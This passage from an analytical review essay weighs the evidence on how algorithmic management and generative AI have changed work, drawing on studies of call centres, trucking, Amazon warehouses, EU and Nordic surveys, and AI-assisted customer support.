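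*Automation and Work Through a Qualitative Lens* (Krzywdzinski, 2026) reviewed 77 studies published between 2000 and 2024, based mostly on interviews and observation. Skill requirements clearly rose in 26 studies and clearly fell in ten. Tasks became more complex in 24 and simpler in 16. Workload rose in 13 and fell in ten. Professionals did best, and no study of them found a fall in skill requirements. Clerical, sales and service workers more often ended up with simpler tasks. Factory operators usually needed more skill, but their tasks became simpler about as often as they became more complex.

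The most striking difference is between workplaces where workers helped introduce the technology, for instance by testing it or choosing what to automate, and workplaces where they did not.

| Number of studies reporting | Workers took part | No mention of workers taking part |
|---|---|---|
| More complex tasks | 10 | 14 |
| Simpler tasks | 0 | 16 |
| Higher skill requirements | 8 | 18 |
| Lower skill requirements | 1 | 9 |
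| Heavier workload | 2 | 11 |
| Lighter workload | 5 | 5 |

Workers who took part seem to have avoided the worst outcomes, especially simpler tasks and heavier workloads, but taking part may not be the reason. Managers who consulted their staff may already have been planning gentler changes, and researchers who didn't mention consultation may not have asked about it. Krzywdzinski also counted a study as showing a rise in skill if most employees gained, even if a few lost, so a single label for the pharmacy would hide what happened to the assistants. The studies come mainly from Europe, because he searched only English-language journals.

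Case studies strengthen the evidence that managers' choices mattered. Cagliano and colleagues (2019) studied 19 Italian manufacturers. Those that automated one workstation at a time tended to leave people with low-skill manual chores, while those that reorganized production as a whole taught shop-floor workers to use data but employed fewer of them. Barker and Jewitt (2022) compared robots in two workplaces. In a glass factory, a robot took over oiling hot moulds, which spared workers some of the heat and gave them more time for planning and machine maintenance. In a waste-sorting plant, managers judged workers' speed against the robot's, and work became faster and more stressful.

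Office software that copies and enters data, known as robotic process automation, had the most consistent effect. It took over repetitive work and usually left more complex tasks, though for fewer people. Klimkeit and Reihlen (2022) studied service centres in Asia and Eastern Europe that did paperwork for other parts of their companies. Managers there looked for more demanding work and trained staff to do it. Without that effort, many of the jobs would have disappeared.

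Pors and Schou (2021) found that caseworkers in Danish public offices spent less time with each citizen once citizens began entering their own details online. Managers used the time saved to give each caseworker more cases. The caseworkers also took on an unplanned task, helping people who could not cope with the forms.

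## Software that assigns and monitors work, 2000s to 2026

When software took over one of the Danish caseworkers' tasks, their managers decided how to fill the time. In many warehouses, call centres and delivery firms, software now makes some of those decisions too. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, schedule, monitor or evaluate work, as supervisors once did. *Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, applies the term to any programmed procedure that coordinates labour, whether or not it uses AI.

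Software that assigns and monitors work takes over the supervisor's tasks, leaving supervisors with whatever it can't do. Workers keep most of what they did before, but lose some of the decisions about what to do next, how to do it and how fast. Nurski and Hoffmann, in *The impact of AI on the nature and quality of jobs*, argue that automating management therefore affects workers' control over their work, and so their autonomy, skill use and workload.

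Owners controlled the pace of work long before they had software, through fines in the early mills and the moving assembly line at Ford. But an assembly line ran at one speed for everyone, and a foreman could watch only a few people at a time. Software can set a separate pace for each worker and record what all of them do. Its defenders say it makes decisions more consistent and work safer, and lets people choose their hours.

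### Call centres and trucks

Call centres already had equipment that assigned and timed work by the 1980s. An automatic call distributor, which airlines began using in the 1970s, held callers in a queue and sent each one to the next free agent. Agents could not decide when to take a call. The equipment also timed each call and the pauses between calls. Phil Taylor and Peter Bain, who studied Scottish call centres in the 1990s, described the work as "an assembly line in the head".

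Truck drivers were harder to monitor because they were hundreds of miles away. American drivers have had legal limits on their hours since the 1930s, but for decades they recorded those hours in paper logbooks that were easy to falsify. From December 2017, federal rules meant to protect tired drivers required most drivers to log their hours with an electronic device connected to the engine. The sociologist Karen Levy described in *Data Driven* (2022) how trucking companies linked the devices to their own systems, so that a dispatcher could see that a truck had stopped, message the driver to ask why, and press the driver to hurry.

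The change also produced good before-and-after evidence on monitoring, because most large trucking companies already had such devices and most small ones did not. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller compared the two groups in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (2021). Once enforcement began, violations of the limits on hours fell, especially among small companies, but accidents did not. Inspectors caught drivers from small companies speeding and driving unsafely more often than before, probably because drivers paid by the mile had less time to cover the same distance.

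The monitoring improved the behaviour it measured, but drivers made up the lost time in ways the device did not control. Scott and colleagues studied conduct on the road, so their results don't show whether drivers liked the job less. The device may have made the job better in some ways and worse in others. A driver can now point to it when a boss wants an illegal extra hour, but can no longer stop for a nap when traffic is heavy without using up part of the working day.

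### A warehouse picker's shift

Amazon's warehouses are the best-documented example of a system that combines assignment, measurement and discipline. When a customer places an order, a program works out where the item is and which picker should fetch it. In older warehouses, a handheld scanner directs the picker to an aisle and a bin. In robotic ones, wheeled robots bring the shelves to her station, and a screen shows her what to take. After she picks the item, scans it and puts it in a container, the next one appears, so she doesn't choose the route or the order.

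Each scan also records the time. Software can turn the scans into an hourly rate, compare it with a target, and measure the gaps between scans. The French data protection authority described three of these measures when it fined Amazon's French warehouse company in December 2023. One flagged workers who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Another flagged interruptions of one to ten minutes, and the third flagged longer ones. Amazon said such systems were standard in the industry and necessary for safety, quality and efficiency.

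Employers can also use this software to discipline workers. In 2019 The Verge published a letter in which a lawyer for Amazon said that the system at a Baltimore warehouse tracked each person's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". About 300 people there, out of a workforce of about 2,500, lost their jobs for low productivity in a little over a year. Amazon said that supervisors could override the system. The lawyer was responding to a worker who claimed that the company had fired him for his activism, so the lawyer had a reason to stress that no manager had singled anyone out.

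The best argument for consistency is that when a program applies one rule to everyone, a supervisor's grudge can't affect how it is applied. But the program can also treat different cases alike. A six-minute gap between scans looks identical whether the picker was chatting, helping a colleague or waiting for a jammed conveyor. A foreman on the spot would have known the difference, but now the worker has to explain the gap afterwards.

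### Warehouse robots and injuries

Robots took over walking and much of the heavy lifting in Amazon warehouses, which is a strong reason to expect better work. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood, 2023) examines the warehouses' injury records with a triple-difference design, which combines several comparisons between warehouses to remove differences unrelated to robots. Severe injuries were 40 percent lower with robots, but non-severe injuries were 77 percent higher.

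*Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (George Mason University, 2025) classifies broken bones, bad falls and other injuries that make people miss work as severe. Non-severe injuries include sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, which often put someone on light duty. These non-severe injuries rose most sharply in busy periods such as Amazon's Prime Day sales. Ravindran and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise to the faster pace at robotic sites.

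Removing the walking from a picker's job can cause strain. A hypothetical picker who handles 100 items an hour has 36 seconds for each, and spends much of that walking between shelves, which is tiring but rests her arms. If robots bring the shelves to her and the target rises to 300, she has 12 seconds for each item, and in a ten-hour shift she reaches for 3,000 items instead of 1,000.

If robots cut severe injuries by 40% and raised other injuries by 77%, the total falls only where severe injuries were more than about 1.9 times as common as the others beforehand. Where the two kinds were equally common, the total rises by almost a fifth. A broken hip is much worse than a sore wrist, so a worker might prefer the warehouse with robots even if its total were higher.

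Simpler comparisons are less favorable to the robots. OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* quotes a union coalition's figure of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, 54 percent more than at its other sites. Verdict reports a similar gap of 50 percent in internal records that investigative reporters obtained for 150 warehouses. However, the coalition counts an injury as serious if the worker misses work or has to move to lighter duties, and Ravindran and colleagues class most injuries of the second kind as non-severe. The findings therefore conflict less than they seem to. The raw figures also don't adjust for other differences between the sites.

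Amazon says the opposite, that its robotic sites had lower rates of all recorded injuries and of lost-time injuries in 2022. The other figures cover earlier years, and conditions may have improved since then, but Amazon's figures are also a simple comparison. In a 2023 University of Illinois Chicago survey, described in Retail Brew's *Amazon says new robots will improve safety. Critics aren’t so sure* (2023), 41 percent of 1,484 frontline Amazon warehouse workers said they had been injured on the job. The survey can't show whether robots affected injury rates without a matching group.

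Workers' accounts are similarly mixed. Ravindran and colleagues read thousands of their online posts. People at robotic sites called the work "not physically exhausting" and better than at an older warehouse, but some reported pick rates two or three times as high and a routine so repetitive that they burned out or stopped paying attention. Robots also created some more varied jobs. Fortune (2019) described a worker named Taillon, who wears a belt that halts nearby robots when she enters their enclosure to pick up fallen toys and clear traffic jams. She found it "a little nerve-racking at first" but got used to it.

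### Drivers, couriers and flexible hours

Uber and similar companies went further and did without most human dispatchers. Their apps offer trips to drivers, set fares, collect passengers' ratings and can shut out drivers whose ratings drop too low. Delivery companies manage couriers in much the same way. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) describes similar systems for people who work remotely through online platforms, from software developers to teachers.

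In return, drivers can log on when they like, and they value this a great deal. Keith Chen, who had led economic research at Uber, and three colleagues estimated in *The Value of Flexible Work* (2019) that drivers gained more than twice as much from the arrangement as they would have from less flexible work. They inferred this from how drivers changed their hours as earnings rose and fell, which is better evidence than an opinion poll. The estimate covers people who had chosen to drive for Uber, so it is weak evidence about those who would prefer a fixed shift.

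Workers who can choose when they work may still have very little autonomy while working. For *Young Workers on Digital Labor Platforms*, Laursen, Nielsen and Dyreborg interviewed 12 young Danes who had taken platform jobs that promised independence. The platforms controlled the work to varying degrees, and the workers had trouble understanding how the systems made decisions.

In ordinary employment, scheduling software tends to make hours flexible for the employer. Piasna (2024) explains in *Job quality and digitalisation* that a program can forecast demand, split the day into short units and match staff to each one. This removes the slack that used to give workers time to rest, and makes the day less predictable. Workers may have to stay available, unpaid, between units to get enough hours.

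### How many people work this way

Until recently most of the evidence came from case studies of platforms and warehouses. For the European Commission's AIM-WORK survey, interviewers phoned a random sample of 70,316 workers across all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025 and asked them about particular practices. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias et al., 2025) reports the main results.

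| What digital systems do | Share of EU workers |
|---|---|
| Record hours worked | 37% |
| Record when people enter and leave | 36% |
| Allocate working time | 24% |
| Allocate tasks | 21% |
| Award points or other rewards | 13% |
| Rank workers against one another | 12% |
| Give instructions | 10% |
| Set the speed of work | 5% |

The first two rows cover monitoring, and a card reader at the door is not much different from a factory time clock. The full control that pickers describe is much rarer, since software sets the speed of work for only one worker in 20. Call centres still use such software more than other workplaces do. It allocates tasks to 35 percent of their staff and sets the speed for 15 percent, although only 69 people in the survey worked in a call centre.

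Software directs work most often in transport, and evaluates it most often in finance, retail and information technology. People who use only a phone or tablet at work are more likely to have such software than people who use a computer. Even among the self-employed, 18 percent say that a program allocates their tasks, though some may have chosen to use the program.

Other surveys give very different totals. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) reports that in the agency's 2024 working conditions survey, 19 percent of EU employees said that a program monitored their performance, 18 percent that it allocated their tasks and 10 percent that it set their hours. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, drew on the same survey to report that 42.3 percent of workers were affected, and cited another survey that gave 51.3 percent. The three Eurofound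 figures add up to only 47 percent, so EPRS probably counted other practices as well, unless very few people experience more than one of the three.

The highest figures for use of this software come from employers. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries and asked about 15 tools, from shift scheduling to software that penalises poor performance. Ninety percent of American managers said their firm used at least one. The average was 79 percent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 percent in Japan. A firm counts as a user if a single department has scheduling software, so the software may manage only a minority of workers.

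Workers may also be unaware of some monitoring. In a survey of Nordic union members, 73 percent were unsure whether their employer monitored their computer activity. Of the Nordic workers who said a program allocated tasks, only a fifth thought it did so without human involvement.

### Autonomy, breaks and stress

Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues grouped the practices into direction (allocating time and tasks, giving instructions and setting the speed) and evaluation (ranking, rewards and ratings). They then calculated how strongly each was related to working conditions, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship.

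| Working condition | Software directs the work | Software evaluates the work |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Able to take breaks | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Stress | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| Flexible hours | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Night work | +0.07 | +0.04 |

These correlations are tiny. A correlation of −0.04 means that direction by software accounts for less than 0.2 percent of the variation in autonomy between workers. The correlations don't support the idea that algorithmic scheduling brings flexible hours to the workforce at large, and they give little support to the idea that it has made most European jobs miserable. They aren't adjusted for occupation or country, so they could hide larger effects in some occupations or countries.

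About 2 percent of EU workers have software that tracks their physical presence, monitors their device activity, directs their work and evaluates it. Their average autonomy is about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than other workers', roughly the difference between the 50th and the 40th percentile, and their stress is about a fifth of a standard deviation higher. Another 7 percent, mostly in transport, logistics and mining, have software that tracks them physically and directs their work, and their conditions are nearly as bad. A further 9 percent, many of them in finance, have software that monitors their computer activity and evaluates their work. Their autonomy and stress are about average, and they are often better paid.

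These differences come partly from the kind of job. People who use no digital tools also have low autonomy and pay, but they report the least stress of any group. Many jobs that now have tracking software probably offered little freedom before it arrived, so the difference in stress is better evidence of the software's effect.

Two papers from 2026 extend the analysis of the same survey. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) examined each practice separately. Overall, algorithmic management was associated with less autonomy, fewer chances to take a break and more stress, but the results varied widely by practice. Software that regulates how people carry out tasks and how fast they work had the strongest links with less discretion and more intense work. The links were stronger when workers faced several practices together.

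*Algorithmic management in European workplaces* points to a different cause. Employees with algorithmic management reported higher demands and more job strain, with the strongest links for automated scheduling and performance monitoring and the weakest for task allocation. Monitoring also slightly worsened exhaustion among people whose jobs were already a strain. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Eurofound did not include pace-setting among the three functions it compared, although it found that employees with algorithmic management were more likely to say that technology set their pace. Being told which parcel to deliver next is much less intrusive than being told how many seconds the delivery should take.

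Region seems to matter as well. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026) reports that the links with lower autonomy and higher intensity appear almost only in the EU's central and eastern members, while results for western members are generally neutral. The paper argues that labour market institutions, such as collective bargaining, explain the contrast. That is plausible, but the regions also differ in other ways, including what their industries make and how much people earn. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found that algorithmic management was more common where there was a union, so unions have not kept it out, though they may have changed how employers use it.

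All these results are correlations. Employers may install tracking software where the work was already hurried, and unhappy workers may notice it more. The trucking study and the warehouse study come much closer to showing cause and effect, but each covers one industry.

### Whether consultation helps

The Nordic countries have strong unions and a tradition of consulting workers, so they are a good place to look for gentler uses of this software. For *Computer in Command*, Jensen, Oosterwijk and Nørgaard (2024) surveyed 6,769 union members in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, concentrating on warehouses and customer service, where they expected to find the most software. Three quarters reported at least one of the eight practices covered by the survey, and 42 percent thought a computer monitored how fast they worked.

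They scored each outcome from 0 to 1 and adjusted for sector, country, pay, age and other differences. Autonomy was 0.82 among workers with none of the practices and 0.61 among those with the most, while stress was 0.35 and 0.58 respectively. These gaps are far larger than any in the EU-wide figures, even though the argument about institutions predicts little harm in the countries studied. The main reason is probably that the sample includes many people under heavy software control and the comparison is between the two extremes. Only 15.3 percent of those invited responded, and unhappy members may have been more likely to answer.

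Jensen and colleagues asked workers directly whether the software made their day busier. Thirty-eight percent said it did and 31 percent disagreed. Among those with five or more practices, 58 percent said it did and 18 percent disagreed.

They then checked whether the harm was smaller where workers had influence over company decisions and new computer systems, or where managers explained their decisions clearly. The table gives the estimated change in each score from no algorithmic management to the highest level.

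| Outcome | No influence | Most influence | Decisions poorly explained | Decisions well explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | −0.25 | +0.06 | −0.28 | −0.07 |
| Trust between staff and managers | −0.21 | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| Satisfaction and motivation | −0.12 | +0.04 | −0.14 | −0.03 |
| Workload | +0.14 | +0.07 | +0.17 | +0.09 |
| Stress | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.22 | +0.18 |
| Fear of losing the job | +0.15 | +0.19 | +0.17 | +0.17 |

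Where workers had the most influence, the links with lower autonomy, trust and satisfaction disappeared. Good explanations weakened these links but did not remove them. Jensen and colleagues conclude that neither influence nor openness prevents the rise in workload, stress and insecurity. The table supports this for insecurity. The estimates for workload and stress roughly halve with influence, but few people in the sample had much influence, so the improvement could be due to chance.

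The same people rated both their influence and their working conditions, and someone who likes their employer may rate both generously. The pattern does agree with the case studies of factories and offices, in which workers who helped introduce a technology rarely ended up with simpler tasks. The Finnish Institute of Occupational Health's *Algorithmic management is becoming more common in the Nordics* (2025) announced a review that linked heavy use of such software to stress and emphasized the importance of involving employees, but the review adds little support because the Nordic survey is one of its sources.

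Few workers seem to get the consultation that might help. The typical respondent scored 0.25 out of 1 for influence. FEPS's *Computer in command* (2024) found that fewer than half of respondents in Finland were satisfied with how their employer communicated or felt they could influence decisions about algorithms. In the OECD's survey, by contrast, managers at almost two thirds of firms said they consulted workers or their representatives. The surveys covered different countries, but managers may also count a briefing as a consultation.

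### The supervisors' remaining work

Supervisors look like a more conventional example of automation improving the remaining work. Sixty percent of the managers in the OECD survey said their work now needed more analytical skill, and only 3 percent said it needed less. About a third also reported a greater need for social skills such as empathy and conflict resolution. Sixty percent thought the tools had improved their decisions, which they credited to better information, greater speed and more autonomy for themselves. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) also reports that managers often felt more satisfied with their own jobs.

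So the same software may give managers more discretion and the people below them less. The evidence that managers gain discretion is weak, because it comes from managers who still have the job and are judging tools that their own firms chose. The survey would have missed any supervisors the software replaced.

Managers were less sure that the software was fair. American managers commonly believed that it reduced bias in decisions, but those in Europe and Japan more often thought it made no difference or made bias worse. Nearly two thirds of users had at least one concern. The most common, cited by 28 percent, was that it was unclear who was responsible when the software made a wrong decision. Twenty-seven percent said they could not easily follow its reasoning, and as many worried that it did not adequately protect workers' health.

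## What AI has done to jobs so far, 2022 to 2026

Scheduling and monitoring software mainly changed who decides how people work. Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, can do parts of the work itself. It learns from examples instead of following written rules, so it can write a tactful refusal without a programmer having defined tact. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it has been possible to automate much of the work that earlier software left to people.

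A job can remain in demand even when AI can do some of its tasks. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better than they did. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that, ten years later, there is a shortage of radiologists, even though the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by US regulators. An ageing population needs more scans, and somebody still has to compare a finding with the patient's history, decide how urgent it is and sign the report. The shortage doesn't show that the job got better, and some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month.

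### What people use AI for

In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos asked 1,106 employed Americans about ten common office tasks. According to Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), 57 percent of those who design software and computer systems used AI for that task. The share was 46 percent for analysing data, 39 percent for reading work documents and 25 percent for maintaining records, the lowest of the ten.

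If AI were mainly taking over drudgery, record-keeping should be near the top of that list. But ordinary software had already taken over much of it, as it did with the simpler half of bookkeeping, so there may have been less left for AI to do.

AI rarely does a whole task. It does all or nearly all of the work for about 10 percent of the people who design software, and for every other task the share is below 7 percent. Workers reported saving time on 37 percent of the tasks where AI did part of the work, and on 53 percent of those where it did most or all. About one AI-assisted task in six took longer than before. Workers kept two thirds of what AI produced unchanged or with minor edits, so correcting it is not yet a large new chore for most of them. Epoch AI did not measure how carefully they checked it.

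One respondent in five said that AI now handles a task they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor. This makes the effect on job quality harder to see. If a manager asks a program for an analysis she used to request from a junior colleague, her week may improve while the colleague loses the part of the job he was learning from. A survey of the people who hand out work will record only the effect on her.

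There is less evidence on what fills the saved time. Epoch AI surveyed 2,021 adults in March 2026. *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports that, among employed respondents who used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, 27 percent said AI had replaced some of their tasks and 21 percent said they had started doing new tasks because of it. Most of those who had lost tasks had not gained any new AI-related ones, and Epoch AI did not ask what they did instead.

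These changes also leave out much of the workforce. In a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 American employees, 13 percent used AI daily and 28 percent used it at least a few times a week. Frequent users usually said it made them more productive, but Gallup found only limited evidence that it had fundamentally changed how organizations work.

### Are the enjoyable tasks more exposed?

Researchers call a task exposed if AI could plausibly do it or make it much faster, whether or not anyone uses AI for it yet. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether exposed tasks are the ones people would be glad to lose.

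The researchers started from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which breaks each one down into tasks, and kept 10,131 tasks, mostly ones that people can do on a computer. Then they recruited 202 American workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Each worker rated tasks they knew very well from their own occupation, and together the workers covered 171 tasks. They answered 33 questions about each task on a scale from 1 to 5. To measure agency, for example, the researchers asked whether the worker was free to decide how to carry out the task, and to measure happiness, how satisfied or content the task would make the worker feel.

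To cover the other tasks, Ranjit and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o answer the same questions in the role of a worker in each occupation. They measured exposure with an index based on AI patents and counted tasks in its top quarter as exposed. They then compared 3,179 exposed tasks with 2,349 less exposed ones, adjusting for differences between occupations and sectors.

The two groups of tasks differed clearly on seven of the 33 questions. The exposed tasks scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom. The less exposed tasks scored higher on awareness of other people's emotions, meeting in person, building relationships and supporting social connection. The exposed tasks include an art director's first layouts and an actuary's probability tables for natural disasters. Counselling a student with complicated academic and personal problems is much less exposed.

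There is some reason to doubt GPT-4o's ratings. They differed from a worker's by 1.1 points on average, almost as close as two workers rating the same task, who differed by about 1.0. However, Ranjit and colleagues counted a gap between the groups as meaningful from 0.1 points upwards. Random disagreements largely cancel out over thousands of tasks, but a consistent bias does not, and a language model might well rate any task with "design" in its description as fun.

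They checked for this by repeating the analysis with only the human ratings, and six of the seven differences reappeared. The exception was creativity, so the claim that AI reaches the more creative tasks depends on GPT-4o's ratings. The workers' ratings give some support to the results for happiness and freedom, but that support is weak because the 202 workers gave only 620 ratings, or between three and four per task.

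The seven questions did not include those about whether a task feels meaningful, worthwhile or pointless. Ranjit and colleagues warn that the main risk of AI is "mass demoralization". Their evidence supports the narrower claim that the computer tasks AI could take are on average slightly more pleasant and more self-directed than the ones it couldn't. Task ratings cannot establish whether workers lose those tasks or how they feel if they do.

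### What workers would hand over

*Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, June 2026) covers the same 202 workers and 171 tasks but is much more optimistic in tone. It builds on the anthropologist David Graeber's idea of "bullshit jobs", which even the people who hold them consider pointless. The paper combines five of the questions, such as whether anything important would change if the worker stopped doing a task, into a score for how pointless the task feels. Processing loan applications and preparing legal documents scored high, while planning fundraising events scored low. Scores also varied within a job. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but recording vital signs less so.

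Workers wanted to give AI the tasks that felt pointless. When a task's pointlessness score was one standard deviation higher, the wish to hand it over was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. Workers also thought such tasks would need less human involvement. The result is not surprising, but it confirms that workers have clear preferences about what AI should take. It is weaker evidence about what AI can do, since Ghia and colleagues relied on workers' opinions of what it could do without help.

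A third study, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026), compares whole occupations. It uses a survey that 2.7 million people answered between 2013 and 2015 for Payscale, a company that sells pay data. The study scores each of 417 occupations by averaging the share of workers who were satisfied with their job and the share who thought their work made the world a better place. It then compares these scores with two estimates of how much of each occupation machines could take over.

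| Estimate of exposure | Score of a fully exposed occupation, compared with an unexposed one | Share of the differences between occupations it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Computerization, from 2013 | 17 points lower | 27% |
| Language models, from 2023 | 5 points higher | 1% |

In 2013 it was reasonable to say that computers threatened mostly the jobs people liked least. By 2023 that pattern had disappeared, and the link had weakly reversed. O'Neill and colleagues, who argue for an economy that does not depend on growth, conclude that AI threatens many jobs that give people satisfaction and meaning. But their measure of the threat accounts for only 1 percent of the differences in job satisfaction, so it barely distinguishes liked jobs from disliked ones. The evidence that the old pattern disappeared is stronger than the evidence that it reversed. All the satisfaction scores predate ChatGPT,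 so the study can't show what AI did to anyone's job.

The three studies seem to disagree because they answer different questions. Ranjit and colleagues looked at which tasks AI could take over, Ghia and colleagues at which tasks workers want it to take over, and O'Neill and colleagues at which occupations contain many exposed tasks. They also measured exposure differently, as one used patents and another used people's judgements of language models. An invented marketing job shows how all three can be right. It has four tasks that each take ten hours a week, and the worker rates how interesting each task is out of ten.

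| Task | Interest | Could AI do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking up campaigns | 9 | Yes |
| Filling in compliance forms | 3 | Yes |
| Meeting clients | 6 | No |
| Settling complaints | 4 | No |

The exposed tasks average 6 and the others 5, as in Ranjit and colleagues' results. She would most like to hand over the forms, as Ghia and colleagues would predict. Her occupation might also have a slightly above-average satisfaction score, as in O'Neill and colleagues' data.

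Before AI, her average is 5.5. If AI takes over the forms and her other tasks expand equally to fill the week, it rises to 6.3. If AI takes over the campaigns instead, it drops to 4.3, and if AI takes over both, it is 5. The outcome depends on who picks the task, and Ranjit and colleagues point out that managers, vendors and technical teams usually do, often under pressure to improve efficiency. A manager with that aim might well start with the campaigns if the company pays most for them.

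### Customer support with an AI assistant

The best field evidence comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) analysed data on 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by online chat for a large business software company. Four fifths of the agents were in the Philippines. The company introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that came before ChatGPT. The assistant followed each conversation and suggested replies, which the agent could use, change or ignore. The company gave it to different agents at different times, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet.

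Agents who used the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained 30 percent. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

New agents built skill faster with the assistant than they used to. This still looks like deskilling in one respect, because a beginner with the assistant can do what used to take months to learn. But during software outages, when the suggestions stopped, agents who had been using the assistant still worked faster than they had before they got it. Their written English also became clearer and more natural.

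The experienced agents are in a less comfortable position. The assistant had learned largely from their conversations, and it passed on what they knew to everyone else. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured the similarity between the writing of weaker and stronger agents on a scale from 0 to 1, and found that it rose from 0.55 to 0.61. That is a considerable change, since a strong agent's own chats from before and after the assistant arrived scored only 0.67. Autor and Thompson's model would predict lower pay for the experienced agents, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no data on wages or on whom the company hired. One manager told them that some contact centres now have their best people review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. This is a new expert task, though there may not be many such positions.

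The evidence on how the job felt is indirect, because nobody surveyed the agents. Customers, who often swore at them or typed in capitals, became more positive by half a standard deviation. Requests to speak to a manager, which had come up in about 6 percent of chats, fell by nearly a quarter. Among agents with less than six months' experience, the rate of leaving fell from 25 percent to about 15 percent. The tone of the agents' messages hardly changed, but that is poor evidence about their mood, since the job requires them to sound cheerful.

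Fewer insults are an improvement in a job like this. The figure on leaving is the weakest of these results, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. Each agent can leave only once, so they could not compare the same person with and without the assistant, and the company may have chosen to give it to agents it expected to stay.

Agents finished each chat sooner with the assistant and used the time saved to handle more chats per hour, sometimes several at once. Managers thought that some agents had probably earned bigger bonuses, but warned that companies commonly raise the targets when too many people meet them. The machine operators Burawoy worked with in Chicago held back their output for this reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company could handle the same number of problems with 12 percent fewer hours of work.

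Similar tools seem to help in other companies, with some variation. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, cites research by Zhang and Narayandas (2026) in which AI suggestions made replies faster and customers more positive, though the effect depended on what the customer wanted. It also notes that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied relatively long and complex conversations with business customers, so results could differ for shoppers' questions.

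The age of the technology is a bigger limitation. O'Neill and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks a leading model can complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, models can do tasks roughly ten times as long after two years. GPT-3 could suggest a reply for a person to send. If a company lets a newer system answer customers by itself, human agents are left with whatever it can't resolve, probably the strangest faults and the angriest people. The finding that AI made customers politer to agents might not hold under those conditions.

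### Writing the draft or correcting it

The support agents kept control of the conversation, but writers can end up tidying a first draft produced by AI. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* examined several ways of dividing writing between people and AI, and more than one saved time. But when people had only a passive part in the early, creative stage, they could be less satisfied and the work could be worse. Being left out of that stage may hurt stronger writers more.

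Translators make a similar complaint, and this suggests how what Ranjit and colleagues worry about could happen. Two people can use the same program on the same task, one to criticize her own draft and the other to produce a draft that she then corrects. Only the second has lost her own part of the work, but surveys that ask whether someone "uses AI for writing" put both in the same category.

As a remedy, Ranjit and colleagues suggest that workers write down their main ideas before the program drafts anything, though they haven't tested this. They also asked 197 developers how they intended AI tools to behave, and found that developers and workers disagreed most about tone. Developers wanted to build polite systems, while workers wanted straightforward ones. Neither preference protects the creative stage, so developers could give workers the tone they want and still leave them correcting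 drafts.

Workers' freedom to choose how they use AI probably matters more than how the tool interacts with them. The literature review *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation* concludes that AI is more likely to support motivation when it strengthens workers' sense of autonomy and competence. It also concludes that workers who can choose how to use AI may rearrange their jobs around the more inventive parts. Where managers build AI into a rigid procedure, workers may just go along with it.

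### Does AI make work more intense?

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a 200-person American technology company whose employees could use generative AI freely. The study ran from April to December 2025, according to Willison (2026). Ye was regularly on site, watching people work and sitting in on meetings, and the two researchers did more than 40 interviews. They began without a theory about whether AI reduces work.

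Ye said in an interview for the university that AI had not freed up people's time. Employees took on tasks that someone else would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent off prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so they lost the natural pauses in their day. They also worked on several things at once, such as reviewing code while AI did another task. Often their managers had not asked for any of this.

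Many of them enjoyed it at the time, and talked about momentum and being able to do more than before. But when they looked back on their work as a whole, some said they felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. This complicates the argument of the essay in Reason, because these employees chose the extra intensity and some still ended up with a strain they hadn't chosen. Ye also thinks that extra effort can come to be expected of everyone, and so stop being voluntary.

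Ranganathan and Ye studied one company, full of people who like new technology, and had no similar company without AI to compare it with. They also don't count how many people felt stretched. Simon Willison, a software developer who wrote about their findings, recognised the effect from his own work and called the productivity boost "exhausting", but he too is an enthusiastic user of these tools. The study is good evidence that work can intensify without pressure from managers, but we can't infer much from it about how common this is.

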